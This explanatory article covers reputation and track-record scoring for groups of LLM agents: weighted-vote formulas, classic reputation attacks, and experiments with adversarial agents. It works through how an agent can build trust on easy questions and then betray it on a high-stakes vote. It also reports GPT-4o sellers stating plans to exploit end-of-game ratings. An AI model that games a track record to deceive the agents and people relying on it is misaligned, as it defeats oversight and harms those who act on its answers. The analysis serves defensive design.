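# Track-record reputation for LLM agents and trust-then-defect attacks

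## What is a track-record score, and what can go wrong with one?

A track-record score is a number that summarises how often an agent has been right or has done its tasks well. When several AI agents answer the same questions or divide up work, the score can determine whose answer counts for more and which agent gets the next task. Online marketplaces have shown similar ratings beside sellers' names since the 1990s, and computer scientists have long catalogued the ways people manipulate these ratings.

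An LLM agent is a large language model set up to carry out tasks, usually with its own instructions, memory and tools. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), describe a standard design with three modules: a profile that sets the agent's role and preferences, a memory that stores its experiences, and an action module for interacting with its environment and other agents. An agent's track record can be stored in the other agents' memories or in a ledger that the system's operator keeps.

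### How a group of agents reaches one answer

Agents usually propose answers, sometimes debate them, and then decide. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran this procedure with five agents in *Debate or Vote*. Each agent first answers alone. In each debate round, it receives the question again with its peers' answers from the previous round, and it may change its own answer. After the last round, the system returns the most common answer, so without the debate rounds the procedure is a plain majority vote.

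Debating before the vote turned out to add little. Over seven benchmarks, five copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B averaged 77% with a plain vote and 74% with the best form of debate, while a single copy averaged 72%. For Llama3.1-8B the figures were 72%, 70% and 62%. Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which an agent's belief works like a tally. If an agent's tally has 6 marks out of 10 for the right answer and it hears from four peers with the same belief, on average 2.4 of them will give the right answer. The new tally is then 8.4 out of 14, which is still 60%. A particular debate may shift the belief either way, but the average doesn't change. The model assumes that agents count their peers' answers without weighing the arguments, so it doesn't rule out useful debate. Choi and colleagues improved on ordinary debate by giving correct answers more influence than wrong ones.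 A track record is one way to attempt that when nobody yet knows which answers are correct.

*Voting or Consensus?* (2025) distinguishes two ways for agents to reach a final decision. In consensus, they talk until a required share of them agrees (more than half, more than 66%, or all). In voting, several solutions stay open until a final ballot, where each agent may cast one vote, rank the solutions, approve as many as it likes, or divide 25 points among them. Which works better seems to depend on the model. On legal reasoning, *L-MAD* (2026) found consensus generally ahead for models with 30 billion parameters or more, and voting well ahead for models with 8 billion, because the smaller models tended to agree with whichever argument came first or dominated. In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026), an "early majority" rule did best overall among the decision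 rules, though a single agent remained competitive on multi-step and legal questions.

### What an equal vote throws away

A simple vote counts every agent equally, whatever its past performance. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Majority Voting* that this is the best rule when the agents are equally accurate and err independently of one another. It can work poorly when their accuracies differ. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, one of them right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, with independent errors. A majority vote is right about 79% of the time, while following the strongest agent alone would be right 90% of the time.

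The remedy is to give each agent a voting weight, which sets how much its answer counts in the combined result and rises with its past accuracy. Weighting helps more when the voters differ more in accuracy. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared weighted and equal votes in 60 settings where the voters were answers to differently worded prompts. Weighting gained an average of 4.4 percentage points in the 7 settings where accuracies differed widely, and 1.1 in the other 53. Both figures are optimistic because the weights were based on the test questions.

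Members may also differ in honesty, and an equal vote gives a liar as much influence as any other member. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) describes a track-record score for groups with adversarial members. After each question, the system divides a reward among the agents in proportion to their contributions and updates their credibility scores accordingly. A coordinating model receives those scores when it writes the group's final answer.

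A track-record score depends on a judge, which decides after each task how well the agent did. The judge may be an answer key, a test program, another model or the agent's peers, and the score can be no better than the judge. Agents that run on the same underlying model form a clone group and tend to make the same mistakes, so they are not fully independent sources of evidence. If four of five agents share a blind spot, their four votes for a wrong answer carry little more information than one, and their individual accuracy rates don't show this.

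### Reputation systems before language models

A reputation system collects reports on how participants have behaved, combines them into a score and gives it to whoever must decide whom to trust. On eBay, for example, a buyer risks fraud by paying a stranger for goods he cannot inspect. Afterwards, he can leave the seller a positive, neutral or negative rating for later customers to consult. ENISA's *Reputation-based Systems* (2007), a position paper from the European Union's network-security agency, cites 207,492 internet frauds reported to a US complaints centre in 2006, of which 44.9% were auction frauds.

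File-sharing networks faced a harder version of the problem, because they often had no company in the middle to keep the ledger. EigenTrust, a system from 2003, was an attempt to keep fake files out of such networks. As an early technical report by Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru explains it, computer $i$ forms a view of a stranger $k$ by asking the computers it already knows for their opinions and weighting each opinion by its own trust in whoever gave it:

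$$t_{ik} = \sum_j c_{ij}\,c_{jk}$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is how much $i$ trusts $j$ based on direct experience. Computer $i$ can then ask its acquaintances' acquaintances, and so on. Under certain assumptions, every participant ends up with the same list of scores. The formula does not account for a vote's age, a weakness that a patient attacker can use.

Hoffman and colleagues measure the success of a reputation system by how accurately its scores predict the quality of future dealings. Scores can do this only if the name on the record keeps belonging to the same party. Such (2013), in *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models*, observes that trust models are built on the assumption that identities are long-lived, and that this assumption fails in real use. Somebody also has to be able to see how each dealing turned out, but Ai and colleagues point out that in some uses of language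 models, such as automated data labelling, the true answer is never known. A score can restrain participants only if they expect to lose future business from a bad one, so a seller who is about to close his account has little reason to protect his rating.

### The classic attacks

Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru's *Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (2009), the published version of the technical report, sorts attacks into five classes: self-promotion, whitewashing, slander, orchestrated attacks that combine several methods, and denial of service, which stops the system from computing or distributing scores. ENISA's list has fifteen threats, with much overlap. A few of them matter most for agents with track records.

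In a trust-then-defect attack, a participant behaves well until others trust it, then does harm when the stakes are high. Hoffman and colleagues call such participants traitors. If a participant alternates between good and bad behavior on a schedule, this is usually called an on-off attack. Trust-then-defect attacks work best against scores that average over a long history. For example, an agent that gives 100 correct answers and then five false ones still has a score of about 95%.

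An attacker can do the same thing more cheaply by exploiting value imbalance. It earns its score on low-stake tasks, where little can be gained or lost, and uses it on a high-stake one. For example, a seller ships fifty paperbacks promptly, then takes payment for a laptop that does not exist. ENISA calls this pattern in online markets "strike and rechange" and suggests weighting each rating by the size of the sale. It notes that participants then have less reason to take on small transactions or to behave honestly in them. Alternatively, it suggests keeping separate scores for separate categories of transaction.

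Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and coming back under a new one, as when a restaurant closes after terrible reviews and reopens under a new name with the same kitchen. Both catalogues discuss betrayal and whitewashing under one heading, because an attacker who can start afresh loses little by betraying someone. But the two acts call for different defences, and each can happen without the other. A bookkeeper can vanish with the money and never need a second name, while an incompetent cook who has betrayed nobody may still want one.

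In a Sybil attack, one party runs many identities that appear independent, like an employee who votes in an office poll from a dozen email accounts. Defenders mostly try to make identities harder to create, by charging an entry fee or requiring a time-consuming computation for each new account. A central authority can go further and tie each account to one real person or firm. Sybil attacks are much harder to prevent in networks without such an authority.

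False feedback makes a score misleading by misreporting the quality of the work. For example, a café owner might get her cousins to post five-star reviews of her café and one-star reviews of a competitor's. ENISA calls the first ballot stuffing and the second bad-mouthing. Fear can also distort ratings. In a 2004 survey that ENISA cites, 38% of respondents said they had recently received retaliatory feedback, been victims of feedback extortion, or both. There is little room for these problems when work is graded against an answer key, but they return when agents grade one another.

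Defending against one of these attacks can make another easier. Hoffman and colleagues note that a formula that reacts sharply to bad reports punishes a traitor quickly, but also makes it easier for a group of slanderers to ruin an honest participant's reputation. A more forgiving formula reduces the damage from slander but gives the traitor more time. Teams of attackers can exploit this trade-off by taking turns, with some cheating while others behave well to rebuild their scores.

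The cold-start problem, how far to trust an agent with no record, is related to these attacks but exists even when everyone is honest. ENISA describes the dilemma. If newcomers are trusted until they misbehave, a cheat can benefit by repeatedly rejoining under a new identity. If newcomers start with no trust, honest ones are penalized because of these "whitewashers" and may give up. One proposal lets an established member lend a newcomer some of its own reputation, which it loses if the newcomer cheats.

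### Being right and being cooperative

"Reputation" can mean a record of accuracy, which is how often an agent's answers were correct, or it can mean being known for cooperating, which involves keeping agreements and not exploiting partners. In RepuNet, a system by Ren and colleagues, 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini rate and gossip about one another. The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Cooperation in the final rounds was 93% with the system and 9% without it. This result doesn't show that the agents' answers to factual questions deserve more weight, because an agent can cooperate reliably and still be bad at arithmetic. ENISA makes a similar point about markets, where a good reputation for selling laptops implies little about selling cars.

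### The profit-seeker and the saboteur

Hoffman and colleagues divide attackers by motive. Selfish or rational attackers manipulate reputations for their own benefit, while malicious ones aim to damage other participants' reputations or the system itself. In a group of agents, a selfish attacker betrays trust when it gains by doing so, but a malicious one wants the harm itself and doesn't care what happens to its score afterwards.

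A designer can deter a profit-seeking adversary by following ENISA's general rule that the punishment must outweigh the potential gain from cheating. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows this kind of adversary in a simulated market of ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o. The sellers were told to maximise profit and that they could advertise any quality they liked, but they were not told to cheat. In probes before each move, every seller showed an intention to exploit the end of the game, when bad ratings could no longer hurt it. The rate was 63% for returning under a new identity and 23% for value imbalance.

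Those are stated intentions, and they come from a market where everything sold regardless of ratings, so a bad reputation did not reduce a seller's sales. The experiment therefore shows that a model can find the weak points of a rating system unprompted, but it shows much less about how well ratings restrain a model when they affect sales. The other half of the experiment tested deterrence by letting sellers back their claims with an $8 deposit, which they forfeited if a buyer successfully challenged the claim. A false claim of high quality earned $6 a unit, against $4 for an honest sale, but lost $2 if the seller had posted a deposit and a buyer exposed the lie. With the deposit option, average counterfeit sales per run fell from about 46 to 14, although posting the deposit was voluntary.

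Neither a deposit of that kind nor the threat of a ruined score deters a saboteur, which will accept both losses to do the damage. Against such an attacker, a designer can only limit how much one trusted agent can do, or check its answer before anyone acts on it. Hoffman and colleagues found that many of the older systems' defences dealt with selfish, rational attackers and with only some of the attacks that malicious coalitions can mount, and that no system defended against every attack in the catalogue.

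## How does past accuracy become voting weight?

A system that votes by track record repeats four steps. A judge marks each agent's answer, the mark changes the agent's score, a formula turns the score into a voting weight, and the weights decide which answer wins the next vote. Suppose three agents have each answered 20 yes-or-no questions. Agent A got 18 right, while B and C got 12 right each. On the next question, A says yes, and B and C say no. The group's answer depends on which formulas the designer chose, and with one of the most common choices, the group answers no.

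### From marks to a score

The obvious score is the share of answers an agent got right, but it is unreliable on short records. An agent that has answered a single question correctly would score 100%. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, avoid this by starting every participant with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. After $r$ real successes and $s$ real failures, the score is

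$$\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

A newcomer scores 0.5, and a participant with seven successes and one failure scores 0.8. In the example, A scores 0.86 and B and C score 0.59. The formula comes from the beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is, given the record. The curve narrows as the record grows, but the score is only the curve's average, so the same score can rest on very different amounts of evidence. An agent with 3 successes and no failures scores 0.8, and so does one with 39 successes and 9 failures.

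Marks can be fractional, so a half-satisfied customer adds 0.5 to each count. A designer can also multiply each mark by the deal's value, as ENISA suggests. Jøsang and Ismail mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales first.

Old marks may be poor evidence about an agent that has changed, so Jøsang and Ismail add a forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies both counts before each new mark is added. With a factor of 0.9, the success count can never exceed 10, so the score can't rise above 0.92 however long the agent behaves well. The score also reacts faster. After 25 good marks, it takes 25 bad ones to bring the score back to 0.5 without forgetting, but only seven with a factor of 0.9. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that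 AI agents maintain together, instead shrinks both counts while an agent is inactive, including the imaginary marks in them. The agent's score stays the same, but the next mark changes it more.

An exponential moving average needs no counts at all. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, use this version as one of their comparison methods, with every agent starting at 0.5:

$$\text{new score} = 0.85 \times \text{old score} + 0.15 \times \text{mark}$$

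In the moving average, the influence of any one mark halves roughly every four tasks. After a hundred right answers and then a wrong one, the moving average drops to 0.85, while the Beta score without forgetting drops to 0.98. The moving average recovers just as quickly, since a single right answer raises an agent's score from 0.2 to 0.32. Some systems use a larger step for failures than for successes.

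Other systems score agents by comparing them with each other. TrueSkill, a rating method from online games, estimates each player's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate from the order in which players finish. Zhang and colleagues based an agent's weight on its estimated skill minus three times the uncertainty, so an agent with a short record gets little weight. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) adapts Elo, the rating system from chess. Two models answer the same prompt, the other models grade both answers from 1 to 10, and the gap between the grades changes the two reputations, by smaller amounts as a model accumulates updates. Such ratings show which agent is better but not how often each is right, and the best-founded weighting formula requires that frequency.

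### From a score to a weight

The simplest method uses the score itself as the weight. Zhang and colleagues do this for the moving average and, after rescaling, for the Beta score. Johnson blends the Beta score with a network-wide trust score and sets a minimum and a maximum, so that every agent keeps some influence and none can dominate. In the example, A has a weight of 0.86 and B and C have a combined weight of 1.18, so the group answers no. Any two of these agents outweigh the third, so the weighted vote gives the same answer as a plain majority on every question.

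Log-odds weights work differently. If an agent is right with probability $p$, its weight is

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Assume for now that the three agents' true accuracies are 90%, 60% and 60%. A then gets a weight of 2.20, and B and C get 0.41 each. A outweighs the other two together, so the group answers yes. An agent that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, because its vote on a yes-or-no question is no better than a coin toss. An agent that is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so its "yes" counts as evidence for "no".

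Comparing how likely the observed votes are under each answer shows why this rule is best. If the truth is yes, A is right and the other two are wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If the truth is no, A is wrong and the other two are right, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, yes is now four times as likely as no. For any number of agents, this ratio is the product of $p/(1-p)$ over the "yes" voters, divided by the same product over the "no" voters. Taking logarithms turns these products into sums of weights, so the side with the greater total weight is always the more probable one, and no other rule can do better on any split of the votes.

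Nitzan and Paroush published this result in 1982. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) proves it by pairing each pattern of right and wrong voters with the pattern in which right and wrong are swapped. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) uses the same pairing. Berend and Kontorovich also show that the chance of a wrong group answer is at most $e^{-\Phi/2}$, where $\Phi$ is the sum of each agent's weight times the distance of its accuracy from one half. In the example, A contributes more than nine tenths of $\Phi$.

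For questions with $K$ possible answers, Ai and colleagues derive the weight

$$w = \ln\frac{(K-1)\,p}{1-p}$$

An agent that is right half the time gets zero weight on two-way questions but a weight of 1.10 on four-way ones, where guessing would succeed only 25% of the time. A group can beat its best member only if that member's weight is smaller than the sum of the others' weights. A's weight is larger than the sum of B's and C's, so the best possible vote only matches A's 90% accuracy. If B and C were each right 80% of the time, the same rule would reach about 93%.

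These results assume that the designer knows each agent's accuracy, when all he has is a record. An agent with five right answers out of five has an observed accuracy of 100%, and the formula gives it an infinite weight. The Beta score solves this problem. Berend and Kontorovich prove that if every accuracy between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the outset, the best weight for an agent with $k$ right answers out of $m$ is

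$$w = \ln\frac{k+1}{m-k+1}$$

This is the log-odds of the Beta score. A record of five out of five now gives a weight of 1.79. A's record of 18 out of 20 gives 1.85, and the other two get 0.37 each, so A still wins the vote.

Berend and Kontorovich tested the rules in simulations with five voters. When they drew the voters' accuracies at random, the formula with the prior did best at every record length. Log-odds of the raw accuracy needed about 60 marks per voter to overtake a much cruder weight, the observed accuracy minus one half. It needed about 13 when they chose accuracies to show log-odds at its best. Many agent systems have fewer marks than that. In *MDForge* (2026), where agents design molecular simulations, each expert agent receives at most five marks per task, and the paper treats the resulting Beta score as only a mild correction to equal weights.

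The crude weight, accuracy minus one half, gives A 0.4 and the others 0.1 each, so A wins. Berend and Kontorovich conjecture that, when accuracies are known, this weight raises the error rate by at most one sixteenth, or about 6 percentage points, over the optimal rule. Much of the benefit of log-odds therefore seems to come from measuring accuracy relative to chance instead of zero. A system that uses raw scores as weights misses this benefit, but on two-way questions it could easily fix this by subtracting one half from each score.

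### Agents that make the same mistakes

The proof multiplies the agents' probabilities together, which is valid only if they err independently. Language models often don't. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, represent each model's error as partly its own bad luck and partly the effect of a factor that all models share, such as the difficulty of the question. If every model has accuracy $\alpha$ and the correlation between any two is $\rho$, then the error of the best possible voting rule falls towards a floor as models are added:

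$$\Phi_N\!\left(\frac{\Phi_N^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi_N$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an accuracy of 80% and a correlation of 0.5, the floor is about 12%, whereas it would be zero if the errors were independent.

Turkmen and colleagues give an example from a set of medical questions. Four models from different families, averaging 72% accuracy, were asked whether axonal transport runs in both directions, and three correctly said yes. A group of the strongest GPT models, averaging 81%, got it wrong because most of them made the same error. Log-odds weights would make this worse, since they give each of those models a large weight and add the weights as if the votes were independent evidence.

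One remedy is to cap the total weight of each clone group. Under the cap that Zhang and colleagues use, three equally weighted clones together count as 1.11 agents instead of three. To apply such a cap, the operator has to know which model each agent runs on. Even without a cap, weighting can still improve accuracy when agents are somewhat dependent. Ai and colleagues combined eight models, two from each of four families, and their estimated log-odds weights beat an equal vote on all three of their datasets by 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points.

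### What each kind of judge can detect

Comparing answers with a key is the most reliable way to grade questions that have one correct answer. But a lucky guess scores the same as knowledge, and good reasoning that ends in a slip gets no credit. More importantly, somebody has to know the answer by the time of grading, so keys are useful for qualifying tests, for questions with known answers mixed in among the real ones, and for predictions whose outcomes arrive later.

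Tests can check code for a problem that nobody has solved before, but they check only the cases they cover, so a program can pass every test and still contain a security hole. On programming tasks, Zhang and colleagues use the examples printed in the task to help choose among the agents' programs. They then grade the chosen program with hidden tests, which can catch errors that the printed examples miss.

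A language model can judge essays, research answers and other work that has no answer key. It can also read the agents' conversation and estimate which agent led the group to its answer, which neither an answer key nor a test can do. But the model may misunderstand the question, make the same mistakes as the agents, or fail to follow the marking instructions.

Scoring agents by peer agreement requires no outside judge. In Johnson's protocol, an agent earns a success when its vote matches the final decision and a failure when it doesn't, so an agent that is right when everyone else is wrong loses reputation. The agents with the most weight also have the most influence on the decision used to score the votes, which creates a feedback loop. Similarly, in *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games*, models with higher reputations have more influence on the others' grades. Johnson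 tested his protocol with 100 simulated agents of seven behavioural types. Reputation weighting improved the precision of the knowledge base by 3.2 percentage points under moderate adversity and 6.9 under heavy adversity. Hiding votes until every agent had committed to one helped more, raising it by over 8 points. He acknowledges that the protocol can't catch a plausible falsehood from an agent that follows all the rules.

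Agreement is still informative if most agents are honest and make different mistakes. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models fallible judges who estimate an expert's competence by how often they expect to agree with her. If a judge is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and his errors are independent of the experts', he agrees with a 90% expert on 66% of the questions and with a 60% expert on 54%. He ranks the experts correctly but underestimates the gap between them. A judge who tends to make the same mistakes as an expert would overrate her.

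Ai and colleagues estimate accuracies from agreement, without an answer key. One of their methods combines the models' answers based on how they agree, scores each model against the combined answer, and puts the resulting accuracies into the log-odds formula. With one strong model from each of four families, this raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.7% on judging which of two responses people prefer, from 89.3% to 90.4% on a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 85.2% to 85.8% on predicting who would drop out of a maternal-health phone programme. The gains are small but statistically significant. The best single model scored higher on the exam, at 91.0%, but without a key nobody would have known which model to pick. None of these models was trying to deceive the others, and agreement alone can't distinguish a majority that is right from one that is coordinating to lie.

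*MiniRep* shows that a track record may be of little use when it is built from estimated marks. Zhang and colleagues ran ten agents on 100 tasks from each of three datasets. They had no answer key, so they used estimates of answer quality to update the Beta score, the moving average and three other conventional track-record scores. When all agents were honest, an equal vote beat all five scores on competition mathematics, on programming and on one of two measures of emotion labelling. When three of the ten agents were hostile, one of the track-record methods beat the equal vote on each measure. The Beta score was the best of the five on mathematics, at 54.4%. An honest group with a noisy judge may therefore do better with equal votes, but the same noisy scores can still help against attackers.

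### Credibility scoring

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh put all four steps together in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*. Every agent starts with a credibility score (CrS) of 0.5. In most of the experiments, the agents answer a question and exchange messages, and a coordinating model writes the team's answer after seeing both their answers and their scores. A judge then gives the team's answer a reward between −1 and 1. The paper states the update as

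$$\text{CrS}_{\text{new}} = \text{CrS}_{\text{old}} \times (1 + \eta \times \text{contribution} \times \text{reward})$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

Since the reward belongs to the whole team, the system needs an estimate of each agent's contribution. The first method is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. For each agent, it measures how much the reward changes when that agent joins each possible subset of the others, then takes a weighted average of those changes. An agent whose presence never changes the reward gets zero. The number of subsets doubles with each extra agent. If the agents talk to one another, each subset would also need its own conversation, because the answers depend on which agents take part.

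Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore use Shapley values only when the agents work alone and a formula combines their answers. The formula represents each answer as a point in space, averages the points, weighting each by its agent's credibility, and returns the answer nearest the average. In all other cases, a language model reads the conversation and divides the credit among the agents.

Under the printed rule, every agent with a positive contribution loses credibility when the team's answer is wrong, even one that argued for the truth. The numbers in the paper's worked examples, which have five agents, instead fit a rule that subtracts one fifth from each contribution before updating, with a learning rate of about 0.1. Under this rule, an agent with an equal share of the blame keeps its score, one with a larger share loses, and one with a smaller share gains. In one example, two agents had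 no part in a wrong answer, and their scores rose by about 2%. This rule is more sensible, but it depends even more on the judge dividing the blame correctly.

Another example shows how that can go wrong. The correct answer was D, and the team answered C. One agent had held to C throughout, but the judge gave it exactly an equal share of the blame, so its score barely moved. The judge gave the largest share to an agent that had switched to C for part of the conversation but ended on D, and that agent lost credibility.

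### How well credibility scoring worked

In the main experiments, three of the five agents were adversaries told to insert subtle errors without giving themselves away. The agents and the coordinator all ran on the same small model, and GPT-4o mini was the judge. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when six randomly chosen pairs of agents exchanged messages on each question. The figures in brackets are the gains in percentage points over the same coordinator without the scores.

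| Dataset | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Mistral (7B) | Qwen2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 47.5 (+8) | 12 (+6) | 75.5 (+10.5) |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 40 (+7) | 11.5 (+5.5) | 65 (+9) |
| MMLU (multiple-choice mathematics and statistics) | 35.5 (+15) | 21 (+9) | 43 (+25.5) |
| Researchy Questions (open-ended) | 52 (+51) | 86 (+14) | 59 (+17) |

The gain of 51 points implies that the coordinator without scores was right on only 1% of the open-ended questions, which looks more like a fault in the comparison than a success of the method. Ebrahimi and colleagues also arranged the agents in a chain ordered by credibility, with each agent able to talk only to its neighbours. Most gains there were 5 to 20 points, but Mistral lost 7 points on the open-ended questions. When Llama agents worked alone and the averaging formula combined their answers, the scores added 2 to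 6 points on the three mathematical datasets.

On the multiple-choice questions, credibility scoring's accuracy stayed within 2 points of 31% whether one or four of the five agents were hostile, while simple coordination never exceeded 24%.

Majority voting, however, is a stronger baseline than a coordinator without scores. Credibility scoring beat majority voting on the multiple-choice questions but lost to it on GSM8K. Ebrahimi and colleagues blame errors in dividing the credit for mathematical reasoning, which sometimes gave adversaries too much weight. Majority voting could work even when most of the voters were hostile because the adversaries often switched to the right answer during the conversation, either to hide or because the honest agents had persuaded them. This made the test easier than it would have been with three adversaries that stuck to wrong answers.

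The agents were small models from 2023 and 2024, which are easier to mislead than today's, so the size of the gains may not carry over. The adversaries were also hostile from the first question, so the scores only had to identify agents that were already behaving badly. Because no agent built up a good record before turning on the group, the experiments provide no evidence about trust-then-defect attacks.

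### If a strong judge is available, why not let it answer?

Replacing the judge with a weaker model hurt accuracy more than most of the adversaries did. When Ebrahimi and colleagues used Llama 3.2 instead of GPT-4o mini to judge the Qwen agents on GSM8K, accuracy fell by 54%. The scores fluctuated instead of settling because the weaker judge misjudged contributions and sometimes failed to follow the basic format. In one case, it divided the credit between two agents when there were five.

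On programming problems, GPT-4o mini received a reference solution and a set of tests, but it often couldn't tell whether the team's code worked and gave full reward to many wrong programs. Running the tests would have been more reliable than having a model read them. On a sample of 50 problems, a single Llama agent solved 32% before talking to the others and 16% afterwards. With credibility scoring, the team solved 16% when the agents were linked in a chain and 12% when they were linked at random.

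A stronger judge could fix the grading, but Ebrahimi and colleagues concede that giving the judge the task directly might then work better. This objection is serious for their system because it calls the judge twice per question, once to grade the answer and once to divide the credit, when a single call could have produced an answer. A fair test would compare the system with GPT-4o mini working alone, without the three saboteurs.

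The objection fails in some situations. The judge may depend on information that arrives too late, as when next month's sales figures show which forecasts were right. Checking may be much easier than solving, as when a test runs in a second on code that took an hour to write. A human expert may have time to mark only one answer in fifty. And the agents may have tools or private data that the judge lacks. A track record is useful when the information arrives late or the expert can mark only a few answers, because it carries earlier judgments over to a vote where no judge is present. The group then has to assume that an agent will behave as it did when someone was marking its work.

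## How does an agent earn trust and then profit from betraying it?

Suppose three agents vote on yes-or-no questions, and one of them intends to give a false answer when an important question comes up. It prepares on 20 easy questions where little is at stake, and gets all 20 right. The two honest agents are less careful and get 16 right each. With log-odds weights, and one imaginary success and one imaginary failure in every record, the attacker's weight is

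$$\ln\frac{20+1}{0+1} = 3.04$$

and each honest agent's weight is

$$\ln\frac{16+1}{4+1} = 1.22$$

Both honest agents answer the important question correctly, but their combined weight of 2.45 is less than the attacker's, so the group gives the false answer. A third honest agent with the same record would have prevented this by raising the honest total to 3.67.

If the system used the scores themselves as weights, the attacker would have 0.95 and the honest agents 0.77 each. The attacker could win only if at least one honest agent got the question wrong. If each is right 80% of the time and they err independently, that happens on 36% of questions, whereas with log-odds weights the attacker wins every time. Log-odds weighting is the best rule when each agent's accuracy stays the same, but it is more dangerous when one agent is about to defect, because it gives so much weight to a near-perfect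 record.

One betrayal does little damage to the attacker's record. It now has 20 right answers out of 21, so its weight is still ln 10.5 = 2.35, nearly twice that of either honest agent. The honest agents have 17 out of 21 each and a combined weight of 2.56, so they would outvote the attacker if it betrayed them again immediately. But if they continue to get 80% right, the attacker regains its majority after about seven more correct answers. If it instead prepares by answering 100 easy questions correctly while the honest agents get 80 each, it can betray the group six times in a row before they outvote it. Larger groups are harder to outvote because an agent's weight grows only with the logarithm of its record. The attacker needs about 50 easy questions to outvote three honest agents and about 240 to outvote four.

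Easy questions don't separate agents by skill. An agent that can solve 90% of hard problems and one that can solve half of them may both get nearly all the easy ones right, and the difference between their records may come from careless mistakes. The attacker's whole lead came from four mistakes by each honest agent, and it may have avoided such mistakes by checking every answer three times. A plain count of correct answers also ignores stakes, so a ten-cent question affects the record as much as a $10,000 one.

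### When betrayal pays

An agent that profits from its reputation has something to lose. Suppose honest work earns it $v$ per round, and let $d$ be its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payment in the next round is worth compared with the same payment now. The factor can reflect impatience, the chance that there will be no next round, or both. A lifetime of honest work is then worth

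$$v + dv + d^2v + \dots = \frac{v}{1-d}$$

If a betrayal ends the agent's career, the agent loses its pay of $v$ per round, starting with the current round. With a discount factor of $d$, that pay is worth $v/(1-d)$, so betrayal is profitable when the gain exceeds this amount. The threshold is $2v$ when $d$ is 0.5, $20v$ when it is 0.95, and $100v$ when it is 0.99.

An agent that earns $2 per code review and has a discount factor of 0.95 values its future fees at $40. If it cares only about profit, it will refuse a $30 bribe but approve a malicious change that lets it steal $10,000. To make honesty as profitable as that theft, the operator would have to raise the fee to $500 a review. It would usually be cheaper to limit what a single approval can release, or to require a deposit, which raises the $40 threshold by the amount of the deposit. A good reputation deters such an agent only while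 the stakes stay below the threshold, and a track-record score does not limit the stakes.

The threshold is also lower when the judge misses some betrayals. If the judge catches a betrayal with probability $q$, an agent that plans to cheat only once gains by doing so when its profit exceeds

$$\frac{v\,[1-(1-q)d]}{1-d}$$

With a discount factor of 0.95 and a judge that catches half of all betrayals, this comes to $10.5v$ instead of $20v$. The punishment may also not end the agent's career. In the three-agent example, the attacker needs about seven honest rounds to regain its majority. Even if it earned nothing during the betrayal and those rounds, it would lose less than $7v$. An agent that can easily return under a new name also has less to lose.

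*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models how people decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. In its models, people become credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information or performing useful services, and the paper identifies when they benefit from exploiting that reputation. The better an adviser's record, the more others will risk on its advice, which can make both honest work and betrayal more rewarding.

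Raising the fee from $2 to $500 doesn't deter a saboteur, because future pay doesn't affect its decisions. A longer career may even help it by giving it more time to wait for a question where a false answer would do the most damage.

### What happens when everyone knows the last round

A known last round removes the deterrent even for a profit-seeking agent, because it has no future pay to lose. Betrayal in that round is profitable whenever the gain exceeds $v$. If everybody expects a betrayal in round 20, the last round, nobody will trust the agent then, whatever it did before. Good behaviour in round 19 therefore earns it no trust in round 20, so it will betray in round 19 too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

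The economist Reinhard Selten made this argument about a chain store with a possible rival in each of a series of towns. The rivals decide in turn whether to enter the market, and if one enters, the store either starts a price war or gives way. A price war costs the store 1, giving way earns it 0, and having no rival earns it $a$ (more than 1). The rival gains $b$ (between 0 and 1) if the store gives way, but loses $1-b$ in a price war. In the last town, the store has no later rivals to deter, so it gives way. By the backward argument, it gives way in every town, so every rival enters.

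Firms don't seem to behave this way, and Kreps and Wilson (1982) showed in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* that the result changes if rivals see a small chance that the store is "strong", meaning that it benefits from price wars. An ordinary, "weak" store then has a reason to fight early rivals, because giving way even once would reveal that it is weak. With $n$ towns left, a rival stays out if it thinks the chance that the store is strong exceeds $b^n$. If $b$ is one half, a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough to keep rivals out while more than ten towns remain.

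Near the end, the weak store sometimes gives way, so a store that still fights looks more likely to be strong. With $b$ at one half, fighting with four, three and two towns left raises the estimate to 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 in turn. A weak store that hasn't yet given way therefore has its best reputation just before the last town, where it is certain to give way if a rival enters.

An honest question-answering agent corresponds to the strong store, a would-be traitor to the weak one, and honest work to the costly price war. Kreps and Wilson's result is partly reassuring because it shows that a known end date need not ruin cooperation from the start, as long as others think the agent might be truly honest. A traitor will imitate an honest agent until the last few rounds, and the number of those rounds doesn't grow with the length of the game.

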